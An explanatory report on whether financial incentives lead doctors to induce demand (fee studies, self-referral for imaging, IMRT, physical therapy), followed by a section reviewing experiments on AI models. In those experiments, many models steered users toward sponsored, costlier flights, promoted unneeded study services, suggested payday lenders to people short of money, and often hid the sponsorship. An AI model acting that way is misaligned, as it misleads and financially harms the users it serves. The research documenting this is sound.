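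Other doctors have responded in the opposite way. Johnson describes a study by Gruber and colleagues of Medicaid, the US public programme for people with low incomes. A 10% rise in Medicaid's fee for caesareans led to 8.4% more caesareans among Medicaid patients. These patients were a small part of most obstetricians' practices, so the change hardly affected doctors' total income and the substitution effect dominated.

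*Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* (Clemens and Gottlieb, 2014) studies a nationwide change in how Medicare adjusts its fees for local costs such as rent and wages. In 1997 Medicare merged 210 payment areas into 89, so fees rose in some counties and fell in others for administrative reasons that had little to do with local patients. Fees generally rose in rural areas and fell in cities, so Clemens and Gottlieb allowed for the possibility that care was changing differently in the two.

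A 2% rise in fees led to about 3% more care. Doctors mostly provided more intensive services, and the total number of services changed little. Elective procedures such as cataract surgery responded much more than dialysis or cancer procedures, for which doctors have less discretion. For patients with heart disease, the extra care had no clear effect on deaths, hospital stays or heart attacks, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out some benefit or harm.

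These results conflict with US budget officials' assumption that doctors would make up 30% to 50% of any fee cut by increasing volume. Clemens and Gottlieb suggest that investment may explain why their results differ from Rice's. A doctor who has bought a scanner, for example, has a lasting reason to use it. The response took several years to build up, and Clemens and Gottlieb found modest evidence that higher fees encouraged doctors who were not radiologists to start providing MRI scans themselves.

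The size of the loss probably matters too. The thoracic surgeons lost a large amount of income, whereas a small fee cut leaves doctors with little income to replace. But the positive response that Clemens and Gottlieb found doesn't prove that doctors induced demand. Doctors with fully informed patients might also supply more when the price rises, and patients could have already wanted some of the extra care but not received it.

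### Doctors as patients

If doctors induce demand by exploiting what patients don't know, they should have less success with patients who are doctors. Early comparisons gave mixed results. Johnson describes one from the 1970s in which doctors' families had at least as much surgery as other professional families. In a later Swiss survey, the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to have had one of seven major operations. Doctors may differ from other people in health, insurance or attitudes to surgery, so neither result is strong evidence for or against induced demand.

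*Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) mainly compares first-time mothers who were doctors with other first-time mothers from families with at least one college-educated parent. The doctors were 2.1 percentage points (about 7%) less likely to have a caesarean in California and 2.8 points (8.5%) less likely in Texas. In California, where the records distinguished planned from unplanned operations, the whole difference came from caesareans begun after labour had started or been induced, when the patient has little time to seek another opinion. In Texas, mothers who were doctors were still 6.5% less likely to have a caesarean than other patients of the same obstetrician, so the choice of obstetrician explains little of the gap.

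Johnson and Rehavi then looked at hospitals where the financial incentive ran the other way. About 15% of births in California took place in hospitals owned by an HMO, which bore the cost of surgery and paid nearly all its doctors a salary. Mothers who were not doctors were almost 5 percentage points less likely to have a caesarean there than elsewhere. For mothers who were doctors, the rate was about the same in both settings once Johnson and Rehavi adjusted for risk.

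This is the closest of these tests to the strict idea of induced demand, because it varies both the doctor's incentive and the patient's knowledge. But only 520 of the mothers who gave birth in HMO hospitals were doctors, and families choose their insurer. Obstetricians might also take special care with colleagues, whatever those colleagues know, though that would not easily explain a difference found in Texas. Mothers who were doctors in fields relevant to childbirth, such as obstetrics, anaesthesia or surgery, had caesarean rates about 4 points below those of non-doctors, while doctors in less relevant fields were only about 1 point below.

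Outside HMO hospitals, mothers who were doctors also had fewer infections and fewer severe tears, so they do not seem to have avoided surgery by taking greater risks. Inside HMO hospitals, the lower caesarean rate had a downside for other mothers, who had severe tears and bleeding after birth more often than similar mothers elsewhere. Mothers who were doctors avoided the increase in bleeding, so their knowledge may have protected them against too little treatment as well as too much.

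Johnson and Rehavi also model how informed patients restrain a doctor. Suppose each patient has a score for how much she needs a caesarean, and surgery is medically best above a score of z. An informed patient refuses surgery she does not need and resents the bad advice. An uninformed patient accepts whatever the doctor recommends. The doctor cannot tell them apart, but believes that a share p of such patients are informed. If G is the extra profit from surgery, the simplest version of the model has the doctor recommend it whenever the score exceeds

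z − G × (1 − p) / (2p)

The doctor's threshold is 1.5G too low if a quarter of patients are informed, but only G/6 too low if three quarters are. Informed patients therefore protect uninformed ones, as long as the doctor can't tell them apart. The same might be true of AI agents, since users who can judge whether a paid tool was necessary would discourage an operator from recommending it to everyone. But an agent may learn a lot about a user's expertise from how they describe a task, and an operator could then steer only users unlikely to notice.

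### How much care do doctors induce?

Most of these studies measure how doctors react to a change. Gruber and Owings estimated how many more caesareans obstetricians performed as births declined, but not how many unnecessary ones they were already performing. Johnson and Rehavi make this point about research on income and fee shocks in general. Their own comparison of mothers who are doctors with other mothers comes closer to measuring how much demand doctors induce, but only for one decision. Their estimate could be too low, because the college-educated families in the comparison group also knew something about childbirth, or too high, if doctors differ from other mothers in ways the records do not capture.

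Laboratory experiments avoid part of this problem because researchers can define the best treatment in advance. The Incidental Economist's *Physicians care about patients and money* describes one that used imaginary patients. On average, participants provided more than the best amount of care when they earned a fee for each service, and less when they received a fixed payment per patient. They also responded to how much patients would benefit. Participants gave too much care to patients in good health when paid by fee, and too little to patients in poor health when the payment was fixed. But these decisions may be a poor guide to how people would treat real patients.

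Policymakers have sometimes used much larger figures. Johnson and Rehavi cite an estimate that as much as $210 billion a year, nearly a tenth of US health spending, may be spent on medically unnecessary treatment. Johnson quotes a White House document suggesting that the country could cut health costs by up to 30% without harming patients, based on large regional differences in spending. Neither figure measures induced demand, because doctors also give unnecessary care when they fear lawsuits, misjudge the evidence or follow local habits. Johnson notes that nobody had rigorously tested whether financial motives explain the regional differences.

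Strong evidence shows that payment affects treatment, particularly where the medical case for it is a matter of judgement. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors act purely for their patients. Researchers still disagree about how much of the effect is induced demand in McGuire's strict sense, because hospital records and bills do not show what each doctor believed was best for the patient.

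## What happens when doctors own the service they refer to?

Doctors who own a scanner, or work in a practice that owns one, order more scans than other doctors. Researchers disagree about how much of the difference is due to ownership and how many of the extra scans patients need.

Self-referral means sending a patient to a service in which the doctor has a financial interest. It is the closest medical equivalent of an AI agent that calls a tool its operator owns or earns a commission from. US law generally bans self-referral for Medicare patients but allows exceptions. Most of the recent research covers services that doctors supply legally within their own practices.

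### Comparing owners with other doctors

Florida doctors who had invested in imaging centres ordered twice as many MRI scans for their Medicare patients as non-owners did, and 29% more CT scans, according to a 1994 study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal programmes for Congress. Doctors with an MRI machine in their own offices ordered about three times as many MRI scans per 1,000 visits as other doctors. *Impact of physician self-referral on use of imaging services within an episode* (2009), by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, reports these figures. It also describes a study by Hillman and colleagues of ten common conditions among mainly elderly patients of a mineworkers' health fund. Depending on the condition, doctors who did their own imaging were 1.7 to 7.7 times as likely to order imaging as other doctors.

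Neither study fully adjusted for how ill the patients were. MedPAC tried to do so with 2005 Medicare bills from six areas. It grouped the bills into episodes, each covering one patient's care for one condition, such as a kidney stone. It then divided each episode's imaging bill by the average for episodes with the same condition, severity, area and medical specialty, so a ratio of 1 means average spending. For nuclear scans in heart disease, the ratio averaged 1.37 when a self-referring doctor saw the patient and 0.69 when none did. Across 22 combinations of condition and scan, spending was 5% to 104% higher with a self-referring doctor, and 68% higher on average.

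The gap in scan rates between self-referring doctors and others seems to depend on how much discretion doctors have, as in Clemens and Gottlieb's study of fees. Before any adjustment for severity, 75% of lung cancer patients had a CT scan if they saw a self-referring doctor and 73% if they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. For nuclear scans in heart disease, the figures were 38% and 19%.

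All these comparisons share a weakness. A doctor who already orders many scans has more reason to buy a scanner, because the machine will be busy enough to pay for itself. Owners would then order more scans than other doctors even if buying the machine had no effect on how many they ordered.

Laurence Baker, whose research MedPAC also describes, found that 14.5% of patients who saw a neurologist with an MRI machine had a scan within a week, against 9.3% of those who saw other neurologists. The first rate is 56% higher. But Baker estimated that acquiring a machine raised neurologists' likelihood of ordering a scan by only 28%, and orthopaedic surgeons' by 22%. On these figures, ownership accounts for roughly half of the gap among neurologists.

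### Following doctors who start to self-refer

GAO's *Medicare* (2012) followed doctors across the country before and after they began to self-refer. It identified 2,803 providers, mostly doctors, who did not self-refer for MRI scans in 2007 or 2008 but did in 2009 and 2010. These "switchers" had bought or leased a scanner, or joined a practice that already self-referred. Medicare bills do not record self-referral, so GAO inferred it by checking whether the referring and scanning providers shared a tax number.

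Switchers averaged 25.1 MRI referrals in 2008 and 42.0 in 2010. Over the same period, the average among about 199,000 providers who never self-referred fell from 20.6 to 19.2. The difference-in-differences estimate is

(42.0 − 25.1) − (19.2 − 20.6) = 16.9 + 1.4 = 18.3

or about 18 extra MRI referrals a year for each switcher. The same subtraction for CT scans gives about 39, because switchers went from 56.3 to 93.9 while the others slipped from 59.1 to 58.1.

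Doctors who already ordered many MRI scans do seem to have been more likely to start self-referring for them. In 2008, before they began self-referring, these "switchers" ordered 22% more MRI scans than non-self-referrers. For CT scans, though, switchers started slightly below non-self-referrers. By 2010, switchers' referrals for both types of scan were close to the averages for doctors who had self-referred throughout, which were 45.4 for MRI and 87.3 for CT. A long-standing preference for ordering scans would not explain such a large increase.

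Changing jobs might explain part of the increase. Some switchers had joined a new practice, where they may have picked up different habits or seen more patients, which would raise GAO's count because it measured referrals per doctor, not per patient. Among switchers who stayed in the same practice, MRI referrals rose by 21.0% and CT referrals by 14.4%, compared with about 67% for all switchers.

Those lower figures may be too low. GAO assumed that doctors had stayed in the same practice only if they sent the most scans to the same organisation in all four years. A doctor who bought a scanner and moved most patients to it from a hospital would fail that test, so the figures probably leave out some of the doctors who changed their behaviour most.

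### How GAO reached 400,000 extra scans

GAO's best-known estimate, that self-referral led to more than 400,000 extra scans in 2010, comes from comparing all self-referring providers with the rest, not from the switchers. For each specialty and practice size, GAO calculated how many scans non-self-referrers ordered per patient and multiplied that rate by the number of patients self-referrers saw. Self-referrers ordered 143,303 more MRI scans and 283,725 more CT scans than they would have at that rate, or about 427,000 more in total.

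GAO then multiplied the number of extra scans of each type by their average cost, which came to $57 million for MRI (about $400 a scan) and $52 million for CT (about $180 a scan), or $109 million in total.

This total leaves out specialties with fewer than 1,000 self-referring providers and any further tests or operations that followed a scan. But it also attributes the whole gap between the two groups to self-referral, including any part that exists because doctors who already order many scans buy scanners. GAO's definition adds to this problem because GAO counted providers as self-referring if they referred even one patient in-house, and a doctor who orders 50 scans a year is more likely to do that than one who orders two. The 400,000 figure is therefore much less certain than the finding that switchers' referrals rose.

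Sicker patients do not seem to explain the gap, because self-referrers' patients were slightly healthier on Medicare's risk score. But in family practice, internal medicine and neurology, and among physician assistants, non-self-referrers generally ordered more CT scans than self-referrers of the same practice size.

MedPAC (2011) argues that self-referral raises the volume of services when doctors are paid for each service. A commission on every tool call would be a similar arrangement.

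### Choosing between treatments for prostate cancer

Several treatments may suit the same prostate cancer patient. Intensity-modulated radiation therapy (IMRT), a precise form of radiotherapy, is one of the most expensive. Some groups of urologists, the doctors who usually diagnose the disease, have brought IMRT into their own practices, so they earn money when they recommend it.

Mitchell (2013) used Medicare bills from 2005 to 2010 to compare 35 of these groups with 35 similar private groups that did not own IMRT services. Among the owners, use of IMRT rose from 13.1% before ownership to 32.3% during it. In the comparison groups it rose from 14.3% to 15.6%. The subtraction is

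(32.3 − 13.1) − (15.6 − 14.3) = 19.2 − 1.3 = 17.9

so ownership went with about 18 more IMRT treatments per 100 patients. Adjusting for other differences reduced the estimate to 16.4 points. In a second comparison, IMRT use stayed at 8.0% among urologists employed at 11 major cancer centres, while it rose by 33 points in 11 matched groups that acquired the service.

The future owners had used IMRT slightly less than the comparison groups, so a long-standing preference for it cannot explain the result. The result could still reflect a recent change of mind. Doctors who had become convinced that IMRT was the best treatment might have bought the equipment for that reason and used it more even without a financial incentive.

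The American Society for Radiation Oncology funded Mitchell's study. Many of its members stand to lose business when urologists set up their own radiotherapy, so the society had an interest in the result. But GAO's *Medicare* (2013) reached a similar estimate of the increase without that funding. Doctors who began self-referring in 2008 or 2009 sent 37.0% of patients diagnosed in 2007 for IMRT, and 54.2% of those diagnosed in 2009. Among doctors who never self-referred, the share rose from 31.4% to 33.1%, so the increase was 15.5 points larger among those who began self-referring. GAO's starting rates are far above Mitchell's, so the two studies did not measure quite the same thing.

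These extra treatments look more like substitutes for other treatments than unnecessary care. Most of the patients needed some treatment, and GAO found that self-referring doctors were less likely to send them for surgery or for brachytherapy, in which doctors implant radioactive sources in the prostate. Both cost less than IMRT and are often considered equally appropriate. But the side effects differ, so steering can change a patient's life even if none of the options is medically wrong. Surgery causes more short-term urinary problems and erectile dysfunction, while IMRT gives some men bowel problems.

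Between 2006 and 2010, the number of IMRT services that self-referring groups performed for prostate cancer rose from about 80,000 to 366,000. All of the growth came from groups made up of urologists and a few other specialties, and none from large practices with many specialties. One possible reason is that in a small specialist group, the doctor who recommends the treatment receives a larger share of the profit.

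### Physical therapy shows a mixed pattern

GAO had earlier found that self-referred services were growing faster than others in imaging, radiotherapy and pathology (the laboratory examination of tissue samples). But GAO's *Medicare Physical Therapy* (2014) found that self-referred physical therapy stayed at about 320 services per 1,000 Medicare patients between 2004 and 2010, while other physical therapy grew by 41%.

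Self-referring doctors generally sent more patients for therapy, but each patient received fewer services. GAO's figures for urban doctors who saw 251 to 500 Medicare patients in 2010 show how the two effects combine:

| Type of doctor | Patients referred | Services per patient | Total services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctors who self-referred | 26.6 | 31.9 | 849 |
| Other family doctors | 16.3 | 38.4 | 626 |
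| Orthopaedic surgeons who self-referred | 72.2 | 26.2 | 1,892 |
| Other orthopaedic surgeons | 61.5 | 33.1 | 2,034 |

Among family doctors, the additional patients outweighed the shorter courses of treatment, so self-referrers generated more therapy overall. Among orthopaedic surgeons they generated less.

GAO suggests that these findings differ from those in its earlier reports because of who performs the work. A radiologist usually cannot order more scans for a patient another doctor referred, but an independent physical therapist can influence how long treatment lasts and may earn more from a longer course. So doctors who refer patients elsewhere may be sending them to someone with a different conflict of interest.

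Patients' needs may also have differed. Of the patients self-referring family doctors sent to therapy, 39% had spine problems and 17% had neurological conditions, compared with 30% and 26% for other family doctors. The American Academy of Family Physicians told GAO that doctors who own a therapy service may also better understand what it can offer.

Physical therapy referrals rose faster among doctors who began to self-refer. Family doctors who started self-referring in 2009 referred 33% more services in 2010 than in 2008, compared with 14% more among those who never self-referred. For orthopaedic surgeons, the corresponding increases were 7% and 4%.

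An AI agent's user could face the same problem as these therapy patients if the agent sends a task to an independent service that charges by the amount of work and decides how much to do. The service then has a conflict of interest even though the operator does not. Counting how often agents call affiliated tools would not capture this cost.

### Research that found no effect on scans

Ohsfeldt, Li and Schneider (2015), in *In-office magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) equipment ownership and MRI volume*, found no significant increase in scans after orthopaedic practices acquired an MRI machine. They asked practices when they had first acquired one instead of inferring ownership from bills. They matched 23 practices that acquired a machine between 2007 and 2009 with 23 that had none. For each doctor, they compared Medicare MRI scans per patient visit in the years before and after the acquisition.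 The change was slightly smaller among the new owners, but the difference was well within the range of chance.

Buyers had also ordered more MRI scans than the other practices before they got their machines, which is direct evidence that practices that already order many scans tend to buy scanners. Ohsfeldt and colleagues criticise earlier researchers for inferring ownership from doctors' referral patterns and then using ownership to explain those same patterns. That criticism applies to GAO's 400,000 figure, but less strongly to its finding about switchers.

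With only 46 practices, the study could easily have missed a modest increase. It looked one year ahead, whereas the response to fees that Clemens and Gottlieb measured took several years to build up. Mistakes about which doctors worked at which practice would also have hidden a real effect. Ohsfeldt and colleagues checked for these by surveying the practices again, but only 20 replied, confirming about 90% of the doctors listed.

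The American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, whose members can profit from owning MRI machines, commissioned the research. The radiation oncologists who funded Mitchell had the opposite interest, and both groups got results that suited them.

The effect appears modest in established practices. Baker estimated a 22% rise for orthopaedic surgeons, and GAO found a 21% rise in MRI use among switchers who stayed in the same practice. Both are far below the 67% rise among all switchers. The effect may also vary by service. *Ultrasound self-referral does not increase utilization in pediatric urology* (2017) reports no increase in ultrasound use among urologists who treat children.

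### Speed and convenience

Supporters of self-referral argue that a doctor with a scanner on site can make a diagnosis sooner, and that the patient doesn't have to find and travel to another clinic. Ohsfeldt and colleagues add that practices without their own machine have less control over when scans take place. They cite a randomised trial in which patients with back pain had better outcomes after early imaging than after delayed imaging.

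Fuchs recognised that shorter journeys can raise demand without any inducement. A patient who accepts a scan downstairs but would have refused one across town has gained something. But if the scan wasn't worth the longer trip to the patient, it may not be worth the several hundred dollars Medicare pays for it.

How often patients get the convenience of same-day imaging depends on the test. GAO reports that MedPAC found fewer than a quarter of MRI and CT scans took place on the same day as an office visit, and 8.4% of brain MRI scans did. MedPAC's 2009 review describes a study by Gazelle and colleagues in which patients of self-referring doctors were more likely to have same-day imaging. Their same-day rate ranged from 11.5% for nuclear heart scans to 91.5% for knee X-rays. The convenience argument is therefore strong for a simple X-ray, which the doctor can look at before the patient goes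 home, and much weaker for the expensive scans that account for most of the controversy.

Sunshine and Bhargavan studied the same question in Medicare data from 2006 and 2007 and concluded that self-referral produces little one-stop service. Sunshine was a research director at the American College of Radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Health Affairs articles explode self referral myths*. Radiologists compete with doctors who do their own scans, so this study came from an interested party too.

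A low same-day rate does not rule out a benefit to patients. As Yee reports in *MedPAC* (2010), one critic accepted MedPAC's finding but asked what it showed about the quality of care. A scan two days later in a familiar building may still be easier for a patient than one at a hospital.

Testing in doctors' offices may also be cheaper than testing in hospitals. In Urology Times' *Urologist self-referral increases likelihood of CT, ESWL*, urologist Matthew Resnick said that when Medicare cut its payments for nuclear heart tests in doctors' offices, the number of tests hardly changed, but more of them took place in hospitals, where they cost more.

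An affiliated AI tool can also be convenient. It may not need a new account or a second upload, and it may finish in ten seconds when a rival takes five minutes. But the contrast between knee X-rays and brain scans suggests that the operator's claim that it saves time needs to be checked for each task.

### Did patients need the extra care?

Higher use does not prove that any particular scan was unnecessary. GAO says that the extra scans, especially CT scans, which expose patients to radiation, pose an unacceptable risk "to the extent" that patients did not need them. It did not measure how many were unnecessary. Ohsfeldt and colleagues raise the possibility that doctors without scanners may order too few scans.

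In a study that MedPAC describes, Swedlow and colleagues examined about 500 MRI scans that doctors had ordered for injured workers in California. Reviewers judged that 38% of the scans ordered by doctors with a stake in an MRI facility were inappropriate, compared with 28% of those ordered by other doctors.

Given those percentages, many of the extra scans could have been useful. Suppose a non-owner orders 10 scans and an owner with the same patients orders 20, as in GAO's Florida study. At Swedlow's rates, 2.8 of the non-owner's scans and 7.6 of the owner's would be inappropriate. Of the owner's 10 extra scans, 4.8 would be inappropriate and 5.2 would not. This is only an illustration that combines two unrelated studies, but it shows why counting all the extra scans as waste could exaggerate the harm.

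Scans can also prevent other spending. A CT scan for suspected appendicitis may spare someone an unnecessary operation, but it may also reveal a harmless growth that leads to more tests. In MedPAC's data, episodes with more imaging than expected cost more overall for all 13 conditions, partly because the total includes imaging. Correlations between imaging and procedures such as surgery avoid this overlap. They were positive but weak, between 0.06 and 0.20, so MedPAC found no sign that scans generally offset their cost by replacing procedures.

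The evidence on kidney stones is the most ambiguous. Resnick and colleagues studied about 18,000 Medicare patients and grouped their urologists by how many CT scans they had self-referred. Patients of the most frequent self-referrers had 32% more CT scans than patients of urologists who did not self-refer, but were about 19% less likely to have surgery. The extra scans may have done some good by reassuring urologists that small stones could pass without an operation.

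The CT result is partly built into the method, since a urologist who orders more scans is more likely to be placed in a higher group. The surgery result is harder to dismiss, but it may not reflect scanner ownership alone. In an earlier version of the study, patients of the most frequent self-referrers were 1.55 times as likely to have shock-wave treatment, which breaks up stones from outside the body. Resnick suggested that some urologists might own a shock-wave machine as well as the scanner, or might have easier access to one.

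Surgeons who own a stake in the facility where they operate tend to perform more surgery. Urologists with a stake in an outpatient surgery centre performed over three times as many stone operations as other urologists, according to Urology Times' *Ambulatory surgical center owners much more likely to operate on stones*. The owners also tended to treat healthier patients. A urologist quoted in Newswise's *Clinic owner urologists perform more surgeries than peers* defended ownership, saying that owners do not have to wait for a hospital operating room and that busy surgeons have fewer complications.

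National figures do not show that urologists who own shares in shock-wave machines draw patients away from the main alternative, an operation in which a surgeon removes the stone through a thin telescope. Urology Times reports that use of that operation rose slightly after more urologists had bought shares in the machines. But the national rate combines owners and non-owners, so owners may still have used the operation less. Medicare bills also omit the stone's size and how much pain it caused, so researchers cannot tell from them which patients needed treatment.

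## Do AI models favour paid options over the user's interest?

Most AI models that researchers have tested will recommend a paid option that is worse for the user if their instructions favour it. How often they do so ranges from almost never to almost always, depending on the model, the task and the test setup.

Research on doctors struggles to show whether owning a scanner leads a doctor to order more scans, because doctors who already order many scans may be the ones who buy scanners. These experiments avoid that problem because a researcher can pick the model's sponsor at random and run the same case a hundred times. But they don't involve a real operator with money at stake.

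### Booking a flight

Wu and colleagues tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking website. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model was given two flights with similar schedules. One cost between $500 and $699, while the other cost between $1,200 and $1,500 and came from an airline that the system prompt named as a sponsor. The prompt gave a mild instruction to promote sponsors. One version asked the model to prioritise displaying their flights, and the others asked it to guide customers towards those flights or to favour them.

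In tests by Wu and colleagues, a large majority of models tended to recommend the more expensive flight. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials. The researchers drew the sponsors at random from a list of airlines, so a model's opinion of one airline could not produce the result. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of customer and style of answer (with or without written reasoning first).

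Every prompt named sponsors, so there is no sponsor-free referral rate to subtract from the reported one. The excess referral rate is probably close to the reported rate, since there is little reason for a model to choose a similar flight at twice the price when the prompt names no sponsor.

Some customers were surgeons, lawyers or executives, while others worked in warehouses or fast food. Maier and colleagues report that models recommended the sponsored flight to an average of 64.1% of the wealthier customers and 48.6% of the poorer ones. They repeated the experiment on other models and found a gap in the same direction. Written reasoning raised the rate for wealthier customers by 17.5 percentage points and lowered it for poorer customers by 9 points, though the decrease could be due to chance.

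An extra $750 matters less to a surgeon than to a warehouse worker, so a model that weighs the customer's welfare might well treat them differently. But few surgeons who saw both prices would pay double for much the same journey. The wealthier customers were mostly going on holiday, to a concert or to see friends, while the poorer ones had urgent family or work problems. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the reason for the trip rather than the customer's income.

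Wu and colleagues report conflicting figures for the two most restrained models. For poorer customers, the main text reports 0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 27% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. The appendix reports 8% for Gemini and 0% for Claude when the models reasoned first. The appendix figure for Claude is more believable because the paper's statistical estimates also put its baseline rate at zero. Wu and colleagues have posted only one version of the paper, from April 2026.

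### Does the size of the commission matter?

In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues told the models how much money the customer had and what commission the website would earn, which was 1%, 10% or 20% of the ticket price. They then estimated how much weight each model gave to the two sides:

P = σ(α + β × (cₙ − cₛ) / w + γ × r × cₛ)

P is the probability that the model recommends the sponsored flight. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The prices of the sponsored and the other flight are cₛ and cₙ, w is the customer's wealth, and r is the commission rate. The model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight is α. The weights β and γ measure how strongly it responds to the customer's interest and the company's.

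Suppose the flights cost $1,350 and $600. The middle term is (600 − 1,350) / 1,500 = −0.5 for a customer with $1,500, a substantial loss, but only −0.005 for a customer with $150,000. At a 10% commission, the company gains 0.1 × $1,350 = $135.

Wu and colleagues divided each of these terms by its standard deviation before fitting the equation, so that the weights would be comparable. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with reasoning, they estimated a baseline of 33%, a β of 0.81 and a γ of 0.35. The probability rises from 33% to about 53% if the customer's loss shrinks by one standard deviation, or to about 41% if the commission grows by one standard deviation.

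GPT-5.1 was unusually responsive to the commission. Most models responded more to the customer's wealth, and several hardly responded to the commission at all, although some already recommended the sponsored flight so often that the rate could barely rise. Maier and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model:

| Commission | Customer has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
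|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

Raising the commission from 1% to 20% made little difference. The customer's wealth made a large difference, but most of the increase came between $500 and $5,000, and a customer with $500 could not afford the sponsored flight.

These language models respond mainly to being told that there is a sponsor, whereas doctors in the standard economic model respond to how much they earn from each extra service. The difference makes sense because the language model receives none of the money. An operator that wanted more referrals would get more by rewording the instruction than by telling the model about a higher commission. A small commission also offers users little protection if the operator asks the model to favour the seller.

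The lower rate for customers who cannot afford the expensive flight is not clear evidence of concern for them either, since the company earns nothing from a recommendation they cannot follow. Models recommended the expensive flight 21.4% of the time when customers could afford only the cheaper one, and 31.5% of the time when they could afford neither. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it to 93% of poorer customers who could afford neither.

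Maier and colleagues describe their GPT-3.5 baseline, an α of 0.81, as a close match to the original 0.86, but the two numbers seem to be on different scales. The original tables give an α of 0.00 for Claude 4.5 Opus, which almost never chose the sponsored flight. The original α must therefore be a probability, since 0 on the raw scale would mean 50%. Maier and colleagues' 0.81 is on the raw scale and converts to about 69%, well below 86%. The replication supports the general pattern better than it supports the exact figures.

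### Telling the model to put the customer first

Wu and colleagues also added a sentence telling models to act only in the customer's best interests, or only in the company's. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended reasoning recommended the sponsored flight much less often with either instruction. Most other models shifted in the intended direction but did not fully put the customer first. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini became more likely to recommend the sponsored flight, and often did so in over 90% of trials even when told to consider only the customer.

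That last result is puzzling, because an instruction to care about buyers nearly eliminated cheating by the same model, GPT-5.1, in Erlei and Meub's simulated market. One difference is that Wu and colleagues left the request to favour sponsors in the prompt, so the model received two conflicting instructions. The sellers in Erlei and Meub's market stood to profit but were not told to favour a particular product.

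In the replication, the same customer-only sentence cut the rate for GPT-4o, another older OpenAI model, from 45% to 26%. Operators can easily add such a sentence, but it is unreliable while the commercial instruction stays in place.

### A maths problem the model can solve

The flight experiment tests a diverted referral, because the customer does need to fly. The test closest to an unnecessary referral used maths problems that current models can solve almost perfectly. The system prompt named the study services Chegg, Brainly and Photomath as sponsors and asked the model to promote them "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit". A student then asked for help with one problem.

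Every model tried to solve the problem every time, so none held back its own work to send the student elsewhere. But several then promoted a sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 47% of replies, Gemini 3 Pro in 39% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%. (The Gemini figure is from the paper's results; the introduction gives 31%.) GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Mini and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never promoted one.

The prompt allowed promotion only when the user needed it. A student who already has the solution does not obviously need a tutoring service, so the models that mentioned one went beyond their instructions. Written reasoning often made this more common, raising the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 13% to 74%.

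An agent that only mentions a paid service does less harm than one that buys it, though. In the earlier document example, the agent would convert the PDF, write the summary and then add that a $4 conversion service is available. The user would lose money only by following the suggestion. Some students might also benefit from a tutoring service even if they did not need it for that problem.

Maier and colleagues found even larger differences among ten models whose weights anyone can download. The average promotion rate was 68%, ranging from 1% for IBM's small Granite model to 100% for two of Google's Gemma models. They counted any reply that named a sponsor as promotion, even if it advised against using that sponsor. After reading 30 replies, they estimated that this inflated the rates by less than 2%, but 30 replies are too few to support such a precise figure.

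### Payday loans

In the last experiment, the sponsors were two payday lenders, which make short-term, high-cost loans. The user had a money problem, such as a rent shortfall of a few hundred dollars, a broken car or a brother who needed insulin, and asked what to do. The instruction was the same as in the maths test.

Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in at most 1% of replies. All the other models suggested them in at least 60%, and some in every reply. In the replication, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mentioned a payday lender or loan in all 200 replies, and the ten downloadable models did so in 958 of 1,000.

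The next table compares four models across the experiments. The first column comes from another test by Wu and colleagues, in which the customer had already asked to book the cheaper flight. It shows how often each model, with reasoning, still brought up the sponsored flight to poorer and wealthier customers.

| Model | Brought up the sponsored flight | Promoted a study service | Suggested a payday lender |
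|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% and 100% | 47% | At least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94% and 93% | 0% | At least 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66% and 93% | 39% | At least 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 56% and 69% | 25% | 0–1% |

No single score would rank these models fairly. GPT-5.1 never promoted the study services but usually suggested the lenders, possibly because it applied the condition about the user's benefit literally. A user whose maths problem is already solved doesn't need a study service, but one who is short of rent does need money. Claude 4.5 Opus promoted the study services, which were merely unnecessary, and avoided the loans, which could do real damage. A model's behaviour with sponsored flights therefore doesn't reliably predict how it would handle sponsored medical or financial services.

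Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights' prices, stops or journey times. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus left it out in at least 95% of such replies, although it hardly ever described the sponsored flight as the better one.

### How agents choose when nobody pays

An agent can favour one seller even if its operator has nothing to gain. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a mock online shop. The researchers asked three models to choose a good product for a typical person from a page of eight, in categories from toothpaste to washing machines. In 500 versions of each page, they shuffled the products and randomly changed prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels.

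A product's position strongly affected how often the models chose it. If all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the bottom right corner an estimated 4.5% of the time, and the one in the middle of the top row about five times as often. GPT-4.1 chose products in the left-hand column more often, while Gemini 2.5 Flash chose those towards the right more often. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product up a row increased its chance of being chosen by as much as halving its price.

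Tests for steering have to allow for these habits. If an affiliated shop appears in the middle of the top row, the agent may choose it more than 20% of the time, and an investigator who expected one in eight might attribute the difference to a commission that does not exist. An operator could also exploit the habit by putting the affiliated shop there, without mentioning sponsors in the system prompt.

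An "Overall Pick" label also had a large effect. Allouah and colleagues estimated a score for each product, and the chance that a product is bought depends on how its score compares with those of the other seven products. For Claude Sonnet 4, the label added 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by about 2.9 (e¹·⁰⁶). This would raise a 10% chance of purchase to 24.3%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the label would raise it to 42.6%. A "Sponsored" label would lower the same 10% chance slightly, to between 7.9% and 8.9%.

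The models gave less weight to open advertising but relied on the shop's own endorsement. This could work against the user's interest if the shop sells endorsements or gives them to its own brands.

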